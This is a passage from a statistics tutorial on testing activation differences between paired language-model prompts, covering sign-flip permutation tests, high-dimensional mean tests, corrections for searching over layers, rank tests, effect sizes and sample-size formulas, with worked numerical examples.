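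The data have to be split before any selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with a common analysis of brain scans. They used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions, then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object a person was viewing and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the task, but for the type of object it fell to about 75% and remained significant. Choosing the best layer using all 12 pairs and then splitting them would be the same mistake.

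### Leave-one-out projection

Leave-one-out projection appears to avoid the need to give up half the pairs. The researcher scores each of the 12 pairs on the mean direction of the other 11. This is a form of cross-fitting, in which every pair is scored and also helps estimate the direction for other pairs. No pair contributes to the direction it is scored on, so the scores centre on zero under the null hypothesis.

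However, the 12 scores are not independent. For example, the scores of pairs 3 and 7 both contain the product D₃·D₇, because each pair is used to compute the other's direction. When d is much larger than N, any two scores have a correlation of about 1/(N − 1), or 0.09 here.

Each correlation is small, but there are 66 of them, and they all increase the variance of the mean. If each product Dᵢ·Dⱼ has variance d, each score (before division by the length of its direction) is proportional to a sum of 11 products with variance 11d. For 12 independent scores, the variance of the mean would be 11d/12. The shared products double it to 22d/12. The correlation also reduces the spread among the scores, so the usual estimate of that variance averages only 10d/12. The true standard error is therefore about √2.2 ≈ 1.5 times the one a t-test would use, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis about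 17% of the time instead of 5%. Adding pairs does not lower this rate as long as d remains much larger than N.

Swapping two halves has the same defect, more obviously. The mean score of half B on the direction from half A is D̄_A·D̄_B/|D̄_A|, and the mean score of half A on the direction from half B is D̄_A·D̄_B/|D̄_B|. These differ only in their denominators, so the second adds almost no new evidence.

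Leave-one-out scores are still useful for describing how well a direction carries over from the other pairs to the one left out, but they need a different p-value calculation.

### Repeating the whole analysis in every sign flip

The p-value of 0.0005 came from flipping the signs of scores after the direction was already fixed. If the researcher instead flips the pair differences themselves and estimates the direction again each time, the test becomes valid:

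1. Run the full analysis on the actual pair differences and record the final statistic, such as the mean leave-one-out score.
2. Reverse the signs of some of the pair differences, which is the same as swapping the two condition labels within those pairs.
3. Run the full analysis again, including the estimation of the direction, and record the statistic.
4. Do this for all 4,096 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations, including the actual one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

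If the condition has no effect, the actual labelling is one of 4,096 equally likely labellings. The analysis overfits them all in the same way, so overfitting gives the actual labelling no advantage. In the pure-noise example, the mean score on the pairs' own direction is 18.5 for the actual labels and between about 18 and 19 for nearly every other labelling.

This argument requires the noise to be symmetric, meaning that a pair difference and its negative are equally likely under the null hypothesis. *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (2021) states this requirement formally. Symmetry holds if the null hypothesis is that the two labels in a pair are interchangeable. It can fail under the weaker null hypothesis that the differences average zero, for example if the experimental condition produces rare large increases and frequent small decreases.

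Every step that uses the condition labels has to go inside the loop, including the choice of layer and the removal of outliers. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists retrospective outlier removal as a common form of circular analysis. Steps that would give the same result with the labels swapped can stay outside the loop. For example, the researcher may discard pairs whose two conversations are both very short, or choose a layer from the sum of the two activation vectors in each pair.

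The test needs little computation because the researcher records the activations only once. For a mean direction at one layer, the test needs only a 12 × 12 table of dot products between pair differences, and a flip only changes signs in that table. With more pairs, a random sample of flips is enough. Jung and colleagues use every combination of flips for up to 18 non-zero differences and 100,000 random combinations beyond that.

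### Testing the whole vector

Sometimes the researcher only wants to know whether the mean pair difference is zero in all 4,096 coordinates, without naming a direction. The classical test for this is Hotelling's T²:

T² = N D̄ᵀS⁻¹D̄

where S is the sample covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates of the pair differences vary and vary together. T² is also the largest squared t-statistic that any direction can give.

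That second description shows why the test fails here. Twelve pair differences vary around their mean in at most 11 dimensions, so a 4,096-dimensional space has many directions along which all 12 have the same non-zero score. The standard deviation along such a direction is zero, so the t-statistic is infinite. In matrix terms, S has no inverse unless N is greater than d, which here would take at least 4,097 pairs. Even when S has an inverse, Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, note that the test loses power as the number of dimensions approaches the sample size.

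In 1996, Bai and Saranadasa proposed leaving out the inverse and using the squared length of the mean difference, minus an estimate of the part due to noise. Chen and Qin drop each observation's product with itself and keep only products of different observations. For a single set of pair differences, the two proposals give the same number:

T = Σ Dᵢ·Dⱼ / (N(N − 1)), summing over all i ≠ j

The expected value of T is the squared length of the true mean difference. If two pairs have the differences (4, 3, 1) and (2, 5, −1), their mean is (3, 4, 0), which has a squared length of 25. T is the dot product of the two differences, 8 + 15 − 1 = 22, so the estimated contribution of noise to the squared length is 25 − 22 = 3.

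Chen and Qin compare T with a normal distribution. Wang and Xu (2021) point out in *An approximate randomization test for high-dimensional two-sample Behrens-Fisher problem under arbitrary covariances* that this can give the wrong false-positive rate when a few directions account for much of the variance, as they may in language-model activations. In the extreme case, where a single direction dominates, the actual false-positive rate is about 7% for a nominal 5% and almost 4% for a nominal 1%, even with unlimited pairs.

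Sign flips avoid the approximation. A flip changes the sign of some products Dᵢ·Dⱼ, and the p-value is the share of flips with T at least as large as observed. According to Wang and Xu, a test of this kind on a single sample has exactly the right false-positive rate if the noise is symmetric, and approximately the right rate in large samples otherwise. The sign-flip test is equivalent to projecting the pairs onto their own mean direction and repeating that analysis in every flip, because flips never change the products Dᵢ·Dᵢ.

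If the noise has variance 1 in each of the 4,096 coordinates and the true difference has length 2, the test needs about 58 pairs for 80% power. Estimating the direction of the difference to a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction would require roughly 4,400 pairs.

A rejection does not show which coordinates differ, how many do, or whether the estimated mean direction is close to the true one. Coordinates with large variance also dominate the sum. The researcher can reduce their influence by dividing each coordinate by the root mean square of its pair differences, a value that sign flips do not change.

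T works best when the difference is spread over many coordinates. If the difference is confined to a few, a test based on the largest coordinate is better. For example, if the whole difference of length 2 lies in one coordinate, T has little chance of detecting it with 12 pairs. But the mean of that coordinate is about 7 standard errors from zero, while the largest of 4,096 noise coordinates is typically a little under 4 standard errors from zero.

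For many prompt pairs, the whole-vector null hypothesis is not worth testing. If one prompt always mentions an evaluator and the other always mentions a real user, the different words will almost certainly make the average activations differ, and a rejection would only confirm this. The test is more informative when equality is plausible, for example when the two conversations differ only in a detail that may not affect the activations.

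### Searching over layers, positions and features

Suppose a researcher takes a direction for each of 32 layers from earlier work, tests every layer on the same eight pairs, and reports the layer with the lowest p-value. With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided sign-flip test is 2/256 = 0.0078, and a layer reaches it whenever all eight scores have the same sign. If the layers were independent, at least one of the 32 would reach it by chance 22% of the time.

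The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 = 0.0016. Eight pairs can never reach this, however strong the effect. Ten pairs cannot either, since their smallest p-value is 0.0020. Larger searches need still more pairs:

| What the researcher searches | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Fewest pairs that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
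| 32 layers | 32 | 0.0016 | 11 |
| 32 layers at 10 token positions | 320 | 0.00016 | 14 |
| 4,096 coordinates in one layer | 4,096 | 0.000012 | 18 |
| 4,096 coordinates in 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.00000038 | 23 |

A sign-flip test on the maximum needs only six pairs in every row. In each flip, the researcher reverses the same pairs in all 32 layers, calculates the absolute t-statistic in each layer, and keeps the largest. The p-value is the share of flips whose largest t-statistic is at least as big as the one in the original data. Because this is one test rather than 32, its smallest possible p-value with eight pairs is still 0.0078.

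Searching across layers still makes significance harder to reach, because the best layer's score now has to beat the best layer's score in nearly every flip. How much harder depends on how similar the layers' scores are. Neighbouring layers often give similar scores because each layer modifies the output of the one before. If all 32 layers gave identical scores, the maximum would be no larger than any single layer's statistic and the correction would not make the test stricter, whereas a Bonferroni correction would still adjust for 32 tests.

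The same flips can also support claims about individual layers. The researcher can declare an effect in any layer whose statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the maxima. Claiming that the effect is stronger in that layer than in the next would require a test of the difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that an uncorrected search can find apparently significant correlations in a network that has learned nothing. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a network with random weights, then correlates the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review is positive. Some combinations of layer and component have p < 0.05. The paper deliberately applies no correction to these correlations and, according to the paper, they would probably not survive one.

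The number of resamples can also limit how small a p-value can be. Jung and colleagues correct for 120 comparisons with Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. Eight of their comparisons have the same corrected p-value, 0.012. This is the lowest possible value, because 10,000 resamples cannot give a p-value below 1/10,001, and 120 times that is 0.012. The evidence may be much stronger for some of the eight than for others, but readers cannot tell from these p-values.

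Selection also distorts the reported size of an effect, even when the effect is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a properly corrected test, and then compared A with B on the same data. They found a significant difference between A and B at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero, because the selection had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

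In *SteerVLM*, Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a module that changes how a model describes images. To check its effect, they converted steered and unsteered descriptions into vectors with a separate model, Qwen3-8B, ran a t-test on every coordinate, and listed the ten largest results in an appendix. The appendix mentions no correction for the number of tests, but none was needed to rule out chance, because the ten absolute t-statistics range from 13.9 to 24.0 and a Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 coordinates would be only about 4.4.

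The sizes of those ten differences tend to be overestimated, though, because coordinates whose differences were enlarged by noise are more likely to make the list. The inflation is probably modest with such large t-statistics, but it would be severe in a study of 12 pairs. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates vary independently and each has a true standardised effect of 0.5. The standard error of each estimate would be about 0.29, and the ten largest estimates would average about 1.4, nearly three times the true effect.

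The appendix then plots ten strongly differing coordinates and concludes that steering precisely adjusts key features of meaning. If these coordinates were selected using the t-tests, the selection partly guaranteed a wide gap between steered and unsteered descriptions. It did not guarantee that the steered descriptions would move towards the intended meaning, so that movement is stronger evidence. Choosing the ten coordinates on half of the descriptions and measuring the gaps on the other half would have given unbiased estimates of their size.

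## Choosing a rank or permutation test for few observations

A t-test on one score per pair or per conversation assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and eight or twelve scores are too few to check this. The sign test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the sign-flip test and the Mann–Whitney test are exact tests that do not assume normality. To compute a p-value, they list every arrangement of the data that would be equally likely under the null hypothesis and count how many are at least as extreme as the observed one.

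Textbooks often describe these tests as comparisons of medians, or as tests that make no assumptions. Neither description is right in general.

### Three tests on the same eight pairs

Suppose eight pairs of conversations give the differences 1.9, 0.4, 2.3, −0.6, 1.1, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.96.

The sign test uses only the signs of the differences. Its null hypothesis is that positive and negative differences are equally likely, so under it the signs of the eight pairs behave like eight tosses of a fair coin. Seven of the differences are positive. Of the 256 possible sign sequences, one has eight positives and eight have seven. Another nine are equally extreme in the negative direction, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256 = 0.070.

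The signed-rank test also uses the order of the sizes. Frank Wilcoxon introduced it in 1945, in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, and it works as follows:

1. Ignore the signs and rank the differences from smallest to largest. Here 0.2 gets rank 1, 0.4 gets 2, 0.6 gets 3, 0.9 gets 4, 1.1 gets 5, 1.6 gets 6, 1.9 gets 7 and 2.3 gets 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the negative differences. Only −0.6 is negative, so the sum is 3. The positive ranks sum to 33.
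3. Count the sign combinations that would give a negative rank sum of 3 or less. There are five: no negative ranks, rank 1 alone, rank 2 alone, rank 3 alone, and ranks 1 and 2 together.
4. Double the count to include the opposite direction, and divide by 256. The p-value is 10/256 = 0.039.

The sign-flip test on the mean, which the previous section applied to whole vectors, uses the actual sizes of the differences. The highest possible mean is 1.125, when all eight differences are positive. Five sign combinations give a mean of at least 0.975, and another five give −0.975 or lower, so the p-value is again 10/256. One of the first five, with 0.2 and 0.4 made negative, has a mean of exactly 0.975. Rounding errors can make a program miss this tie and report 8/256 = 0.031, so the comparison should allow a small tolerance.

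The t-statistic for the same data is 2.88, which gives p = 0.024. The tests disagree much more when one value is extreme, for instance because the model got stuck repeating itself in one conversation. The table shows how the p-values change when one difference is ten times as large.

| Test | Original data | 2.3 becomes 23 | −0.6 becomes −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
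| Signed-rank test | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.84 |
| t-test | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Raising 2.3 to 23 moves the mean further from zero, but the t-test result is no longer significant because the standard deviation grows by a larger factor. The sign-flip test is unaffected because the large value appears in every flip. An extreme value with the opposite sign, however, nearly cancels the other seven in the mean, while in the signed-rank test it can count for no more than rank 8.

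Jung and colleagues used the sign-flip test on means in their steering study of October 2026. They list every sign combination when there are at most 18 non-zero differences, which gives up to 262,144 combinations. Zeros don't count toward the limit because flipping them changes nothing. With more than 18, they sample combinations and add one to both the number of extreme results and the total, so the p-value can't be zero.

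### What a rejection means for paired data

The sign test makes the fewest assumptions. It requires the pairs to be independent and, under the null hypothesis, equally likely to favour either condition. A rejection means that one condition scores higher in more than half of such pairs, but the test doesn't measure how much higher.

If no differences are zero, this tests the median difference, which can differ from the difference between the medians. Suppose three pairs have the scores 3 and 2, 5 and 4, and 1 and 6. The differences are +1, +1 and −5, so the median difference is +1. The median score is 3 in the first condition and 4 in the second, so the difference between the medians is −1.

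The signed-rank and sign-flip tests have a stronger null hypothesis, that the pair differences are symmetric about zero. The Real Statistics tutorial *Wilcoxon Signed-Ranks Test for Paired Samples* states the null hypothesis this way and recommends the sign test when the differences are clearly skewed. If the researcher assumes the differences are symmetric around some value, a rejection shows that this value, which is both their mean and their median, is not zero. Without that assumption, a rejection may reflect a skewed distribution whose mean or median is zero.

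In a medical trial, a coin toss can determine which member of each pair gets the treatment. If the treatment has no effect, the toss alone determines the sign of each difference, so the difference is distributed symmetrically around zero. A language-model experiment usually runs both versions of every prompt, so there is no random assignment to guarantee this symmetry. If the model samples its replies and the opening message has no effect, the two conversations in a pair are draws from the same process, and their difference is symmetric even when the individual scores are very skewed. If the researcher instead records activations on fixed text, each difference is a fixed number, and the researcher has to assume that the differences would be symmetric across the scenarios they could have written.

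Suppose this assumption is wrong, and mentioning an evaluator lowers the score by about 1 in 90% of scenarios but raises it by 9 in the other 10%, so the average effect is zero. With eight pairs, all the differences are negative with probability 0.9⁸ = 43%, and all three exact tests then give p = 0.0078. Rejection is correct for the sign test, because the effect is negative in most scenarios. For the other two tests, rejection would mislead anyone who read it as a claim about the mean. A t-test has the same problem, because eight values all close to −1 produce a very large t-statistic.

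A larger sample solves the problem of skewed differences for the sign-flip test on the mean, as Wang and Xu's result implies, but not for the signed-rank test. In large samples, the signed-rank test tests whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive more often than negative, which can be true of skewed data even when the mean is zero. The sign-flip test on the mean is therefore the better choice for claims about the average effect.

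### The Mann–Whitney test for separate groups

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, applies when the conversations in the two conditions are not matched. Suppose four conversations that mention an evaluator score 2.1, 3.4, 1.7 and 2.8, and four unrelated conversations that mention a real user score 0.9, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.5. The researcher compares every score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often the evaluator conversation scores higher, a count called U. The evaluator conversation scores higher in all 16 comparisons except 1.7 against 1.9, so U = 15.

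Under the null hypothesis, both groups come from the same distribution, so any four of the eight scores are equally likely to be the evaluator group's. There are 70 ways to choose four scores from eight. One gives U = 16, one gives U = 15, and two more are equally extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70 = 0.057. With four conversations per group, a single reversed comparison out of 16 raises p above 0.05.

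The count relies on exchangeability, meaning that swapping scores between the groups would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true. This requires independent conversations and distributions that match in spread and shape as well as in centre. Many descriptions of the test omit this assumption. *How do my distributions differ?* (2026) says the test needs no assumptions because it is distribution-free. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* says it examines differences between medians.

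The test can give a small p-value even when the two groups have the same median. Suppose each group has 21 conversations and a median score of exactly 5. In the evaluator group, ten scores are near 0 and ten are just above 5. In the user group, ten are just below 5 and ten are near 10. The evaluator score is higher in only 27% of the 441 between-group pairs, counting the tie as half, and the test gives p ≈ 0.01. *Statistics decrypted* therefore accepts the test as a comparison of medians only if the two distributions have the same shape.

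A difference in spread can also cause false rejections, even when the means and medians are equal, according to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*. In the extreme case, the scores in one group are so spread out that each is equally likely to fall above all the scores in the other group or below all of them. Neither group tends to be higher, yet with 12 conversations per group a test at the 0.05 level rejects about 15% of the time. A difference in spread could easily arise in an activation study, for instance if mentioning an evaluator makes the model's internal states more varied without moving their average.

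These mistakes have a long history. *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications* (2014) reports that over a third of the articles in the journal *Experimental Economics* used the Mann–Whitney test, and cites the statisticians Chung and Romano's view that researchers across disciplines have generally misused it.

One remedy is to studentise U, which means dividing its distance from its expected value by an estimate of its standard error, and recalculating this ratio for every rearrangement. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that the resulting test is still exact when the two distributions are identical, and that in large samples it is also approximately valid for testing whether one group tends to score higher. The Brunner–Munzel test uses a similar correction. Neither test is guaranteed to be valid with four or five conversations per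 group if the spreads differ. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) shows that a permutation test comparing medians is generally invalid for claims about medians, even with unlimited data, and that studentising corrects this too.

With so few conversations, it is safer to conclude from a Mann–Whitney rejection only that the two sets of scores come from different distributions. Plotting every score lets readers judge whether the difference is mainly in level or in spread.

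### The smallest p-value a test can give

An exact p-value cannot be lower than the share of arrangements that give the most extreme result. For the three paired tests, only two of the 2ᴺ sign combinations are that extreme, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴺ. For the Mann–Whitney test, it is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the conversations into groups of the given sizes.

| N | Paired tests with N pairs | Mann–Whitney test with N per group |
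|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 0.0000007 |

With five pairs, a two-sided rank or permutation test cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower, however strong the effect. The dental review's claim that the Mann–Whitney test cannot reach 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total is correct for two-sided tests. A one-sided test on groups of three and four can reach 1/35 ≈ 0.029, but is valid only if the researcher predicted the direction in advance.

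Pairs can still be better than separate groups, despite the limits in the table, because pairing removes the differences between scenarios. If scenarios contribute a variance of 4 to the scores and other variation contributes 1, the standard error of the difference between two separate groups is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as with the same number of scores arranged in pairs. It is wrong to run the Mann–Whitney test on paired data to get a lower limit, because the test requires independent groups and paired scores are not independent.

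The attainable p-values are also far apart. With eight pairs, the sign test can give 0.0078 or 0.070 but nothing in between, so at the 0.05 level it rejects only when all eight differences have the same sign. The signed-rank test has more possible p-values, and its actual false-positive rate at the same level and sample size is 3.9%.

Statistical software often replaces the exact count with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as the rank sum. The tutorial suggests using this approximation for more than 25 pairs but notes that others put the threshold anywhere from 15 to about 50. With five positive differences out of five, the basic approximation gives p = 0.043, while the exact value is 0.0625. With three conversations per group and complete separation, it gives 0.0495 instead of 0.10. Both approximate values fall below 0.05, which the exact test cannot do at these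 sample sizes. The approximation can also give a p-value that is too large. With 12 positive differences out of 12, it gives 0.0022 instead of 0.0005. A continuity correction reduces the errors in the first two cases, but the approximation is unnecessary for samples this small because a computer can quickly list even the 4,096 sign combinations for 12 pairs.

### Ties and zeros

Scores that can take only a few values often produce equal differences and differences of zero. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering activations makes two models write in Arabic dialects. Another model rated each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The difference between two paired ratings of one quality can only be a whole number from −4 to 4, so 300 prompts are bound to produce many ties.

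Rounding the eight differences to the nearest half gives 2, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 0. The signed-rank test usually discards the zero and gives tied values the average of the ranks they share. The two differences of size 0.5 share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the two of size 1 each get 3.5. The negative rank sum is 1.5. Three of the 128 combinations of seven signs have a sum that low, so the two-sided p-value is 6/128 = 0.047. This p-value is still exact because the count uses the tied ranks. Printed tables assume no ties, and some programs switch to the normal approximation when they find one, so the researcher should check which method the software used.

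Discarding zeros lowers the number of pairs that count, and it can also make the evidence for a positive effect appear stronger when every difference is lowered. The statistician Pratt considered the differences 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. After the zero is dropped, the one-sided p-value is 0.017. If every difference in the original data is instead lowered by 0.5, there is no zero to drop and the p-value is 0.013. Pratt's solution is to include the zeros when assigning ranks and leave them out only when adding the ranks up. This gives 0.012 for the original data, so lowering the differences no longer reduces the p-value.

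The sign-flip test on the mean needs no special rule for ties. In the Mann–Whitney test, a tied comparison counts as half a win, and the p-value should be calculated by rearranging the actual scores between the two groups.

### Effect sizes that go with the tests

A rank test can be reported with an estimate and an interval in the original units. For paired data, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the averages of every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The eight differences here give 36 averages, with a median of 1.00, close to the mean difference of 0.975. Three of the averages are negative, and the negative rank sum is also three. These two numbers are always equal when there are no ties or zeros.

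The same 36 averages give a confidence interval, which runs from 0.15 to 1.90. It leaves out the three lowest and three highest averages because the signed-rank test with eight pairs rejects at the 0.05 level when the smaller rank sum is 3 or less. If the differences are symmetric, the confidence level is exactly 1 − 10/256 = 96.1%. The t-interval, from 0.17 to 1.78, is slightly narrower but assumes normality. The sign test's interval has to run from the lowest difference, −0.6, to the highest, 2.3.

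For separate groups, the estimate is the median of all differences between a score in one group and a score in the other. The 16 differences in the example have a median of 1.35 and range from −0.2 to 2.9. With four scores per group, the test rejects only when every score in one group is higher than every score in the other, so the 97.1% confidence interval is this full range. The estimate and its interval describe a shift between the groups, so they assume the two distributions have the same shape.

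The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen score from one group exceeds a randomly chosen score from the other. Its estimate is U divided by the number of comparisons, here 15/16 = 0.94. This equals the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. In paired data, the natural equivalent is the share of pairs with a positive difference, which is 7/8 = 0.875 in the worked example. The exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0.47 to 0.997, so eight pairs are too few to estimate precisely how consistent the effect is.

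The rank-biserial correlation rescales these results to run from −1 to 1. For pairs, it is the positive rank sum minus the negative one, divided by their total, or (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83. For separate groups, it is twice the probability of superiority, minus one, or 0.875. Many papers instead report r = z/√n, where z comes from the normal approximation. The tutorial notes that people disagree about whether n counts pairs or individual measurements, and whether it includes pairs with no difference. In its example of 30 couples, two of which have no difference, z is 2.57, so r ranges from 0.33 to 0.49 depending on the choice of n. The rank-biserial correlation for the same data is 0.56.

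None of these rank-based measures shows how large an effect is in practical terms. Elozeiri's team compared two ways of altering activations, one that adds a direction and one that rescales selected neurons. For one model writing Saudi Arabic, adding a direction raised the dialect authenticity rating by an average of 0.28 points more than rescaling did, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.74. For another model writing Moroccan Arabic, the advantage was 0.98 points, but the correlation was only 0.53. The first effect was probably small but consistent among the prompts whose rating changed. Reporting both the average difference and the correlation, as the team did, lets readers distinguish the size of an effect from its consistency.

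The direction of an effect also needs reporting. In the same study, rescaling neurons differed significantly from leaving the model unchanged in 27 of 40 signed-rank tests, but rescaling did better in only seven of those.

### When a t-test is the better choice

Rank tests discard information about the size of the scores, but they usually lose little power. Relative efficiency measures this loss by comparing how many observations two tests need for the same power when the effect is weak and the sample is large. For normal data, Mood calculated in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* that the two-group rank test has an efficiency of 3/π ≈ 0.955 relative to the t-test. The signed-rank test has the same efficiency, so it needs about 105 pairs where a t-test needs 100. The sign test has an efficiency of only 2/π ≈ 0.64 and needs about 157 pairs.

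Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency of the rank tests relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 when two distributions differ only by a shift, or when a single symmetric distribution shifts away from zero. In the worst case, the rank test needs 116 observations for every 100 in a t-test. There is no limit to how much less efficient the t-test can be than the rank test. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the t-test needs 150 observations for every 100 in the rank test.

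These figures apply to large samples. With five pairs, a two-sided signed-rank test can never reject at the 0.05 level, whereas a t-test rejects if the mean difference is at least 1.24 standard deviations from zero. The t-test is then the only one of these tests that can reject, but its p-value depends entirely on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, which five pairs are too few to check. Larger datasets that use the same score and similar scenarios can support this assumption. Averaging each conversation over hundreds of tokens is not enough, because it makes the noise within a conversation more nearly normal but does not affect the differences between scenarios.

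The t-test is also the natural choice when the goal is to compare means and the scores have no extreme values. Elozeiri's team used signed-rank tests for their 1-to-5 ratings but t-tests for processing time, which they measured on 30 prompts. The mean matters for processing time because the total time needed to run the model depends on it. Rescaling neurons increased the time per token by 1.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.15% to 1.54%. For two separate groups with unequal spreads, Welch's t-test, which estimates each group's variance separately, is better than the Mann–Whitney test for comparing means.

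With six or more pairs and no outside evidence of normality, the signed-rank test is a good default if extreme scores are likely, and the sign-flip test on the mean is a good default if the claim concerns the average. If the differences may be skewed, the sign test is safer, though it needs more pairs. The researcher has to choose the test before seeing the scores, because running all four tests and reporting the lowest p-value would be another uncorrected search.

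## Calculating the sample size for a rank test

A short formula gives a first estimate of the sample size for a rank test. For the signed-rank test on paired conversations, at the usual 80% power and two-sided significance level of 0.05, it gives 39 pairs if the mean difference is half a standard deviation and 19 if it is 0.8 standard deviations. The formula is least accurate for strong effects and small samples, which matter most in activation studies, so the final number should come from a simulation of the planned experiment.

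### How Noether's formulas work

In 1987, the statistician Gottfried Noether published sample-size formulas for several rank tests. Each formula starts from a test statistic S, such as the number of positive differences. S has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ under the null hypothesis, and mean μ and standard deviation σ if the effect is real. Noether treats S as normally distributed in both cases.

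A two-sided test at significance level α rejects when S is more than z_α/2 × σ₀ away from μ₀, where z_α/2 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. To reject with probability 1 − β, the mean μ has to lie a further z_β × σ beyond that threshold:

μ − μ₀ = z_α/2 σ₀ + z_β σ

Noether then assumes that the effect does not change the standard deviation, so σ = σ₀. Dividing by σ₀ and squaring gives

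((μ − μ₀)/σ₀)² = (z_α/2 + z_β)²

At a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, the right-hand side is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5, so the researcher needs about a third more observations.

The left-hand side depends on the test. For the sign test, let p be the probability that a pair difference is positive. The expected number of positive differences among N pairs is Np, compared with N/2 under the null hypothesis, where the variance is N/4. The left-hand side is therefore 4N(p − ½)², and

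N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [4(p − ½)²]

For the signed-rank test, let p′ be the probability that two randomly chosen pair differences have a positive sum. The positive rank sum equals the number of positive averages among all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. There are about N²/2 of these averages, so the effect moves the mean of the rank sum by about N²(p′ − ½)/2. The null variance is about N³/12, which gives

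N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [3(p′ − ½)²]

For the Mann–Whitney test, N is the total number of conversations, c is the share of them in one group, and p is the probability of superiority. The test makes c(1 − c)N² comparisons, and its null variance is about c(1 − c)N³/12. Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, derive the result:

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [12c(1 − c)(p − ½)²]

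With equal groups, 12c(1 − c) is 3.

### From a standardised effect to a probability

Researchers usually think of an effect in standard deviations, but these formulas require a probability. If the pair differences are normal with standardised effect δ, then p = Φ(δ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The sum of two differences has twice the mean but √2 times the standard deviation, so p′ = Φ(√2 δ).

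For δ = 0.5, p′ is Φ(0.707) = 0.760, and the signed-rank formula gives 7.85/(3 × 0.260²) = 38.6, or 39 pairs. For δ = 0.8, p′ is 0.871 and the formula gives 19.003. I would round that to 19 pairs, though software that always rounds up gives 20.

For two separate groups, let d be the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within each group. Then p = Φ(d/√2). A difference of 0.8 standard deviations gives p = 0.714 and N = 57.03, which rounds up to 58 conversations in two groups of 29.

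d and δ are easy to confuse because both express effects in standard deviations, but d uses the standard deviation of the scores and δ uses that of the pair differences. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of r, then δ = d/√(2(1 − r)). The two are equal when r = 0.5, but when r = 0.8, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a δ of 1.26.

Using the wrong effect-size conversion can make a planned sample too small. *Formulae for power analyses for one-sample t and sign tests*, on the CBU statistics Wiki, calculates the sample size for a signed-rank test from ten observed differences in two ways. The first estimates p′ directly. The positive ranks sum to 44 and seven differences are positive, so 44 − 7 = 37 of the 45 pairings of different observations have a positive sum. This gives p′ = 0.82 and a sample size of 26 pairs. The second method converts the test's z-value to a correlation and then to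 an effect size of 0.81, which gives only 15 pairs. But the conversion from correlation to effect size is for separate groups. The ten differences have a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 3.3, so δ is 0.57, and a t-test would also need 26 pairs.

The Mann–Whitney formula also gives a larger total sample size when the groups are unequal. Suppose d is 0.8 and the researcher has only 20 conversations in which the model shows a rare behaviour. The formula then gives 50 conversations without the behaviour, for a total of 70 instead of the 58 needed with equal groups. With only 14 examples of the behaviour, no number of other conversations would be enough.

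A stricter significance level also requires a larger sample. For 32 layers, the Bonferroni level of 0.0016 increases z_α/2 from 1.96 to 3.16, which doubles the required sample size. At δ = 0.8, the signed-rank test would need 39 pairs instead of 19.

### Where the formulas fail

Noether's formula assumes that σ = σ₀, which is reasonable when the effect is weak. When the effect is strong, nearly every difference is positive and the rank sum varies much less than under the null hypothesis, so the formula gives too many pairs. Even for an infinitely strong effect, where p′ = 1, it gives 7.85/(3 × 0.25) = 10.5, or 11 pairs. Six are enough, because the signed-rank test then rejects whenever all six differences have the same sign. With δ = 2, all six are positive 87% of the time.

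The t-test needs 15 pairs at δ = 0.8. Dividing by the signed-rank test's relative efficiency of 0.955 gives 15.7, so the signed-rank test probably needs about 16 pairs rather than 19.

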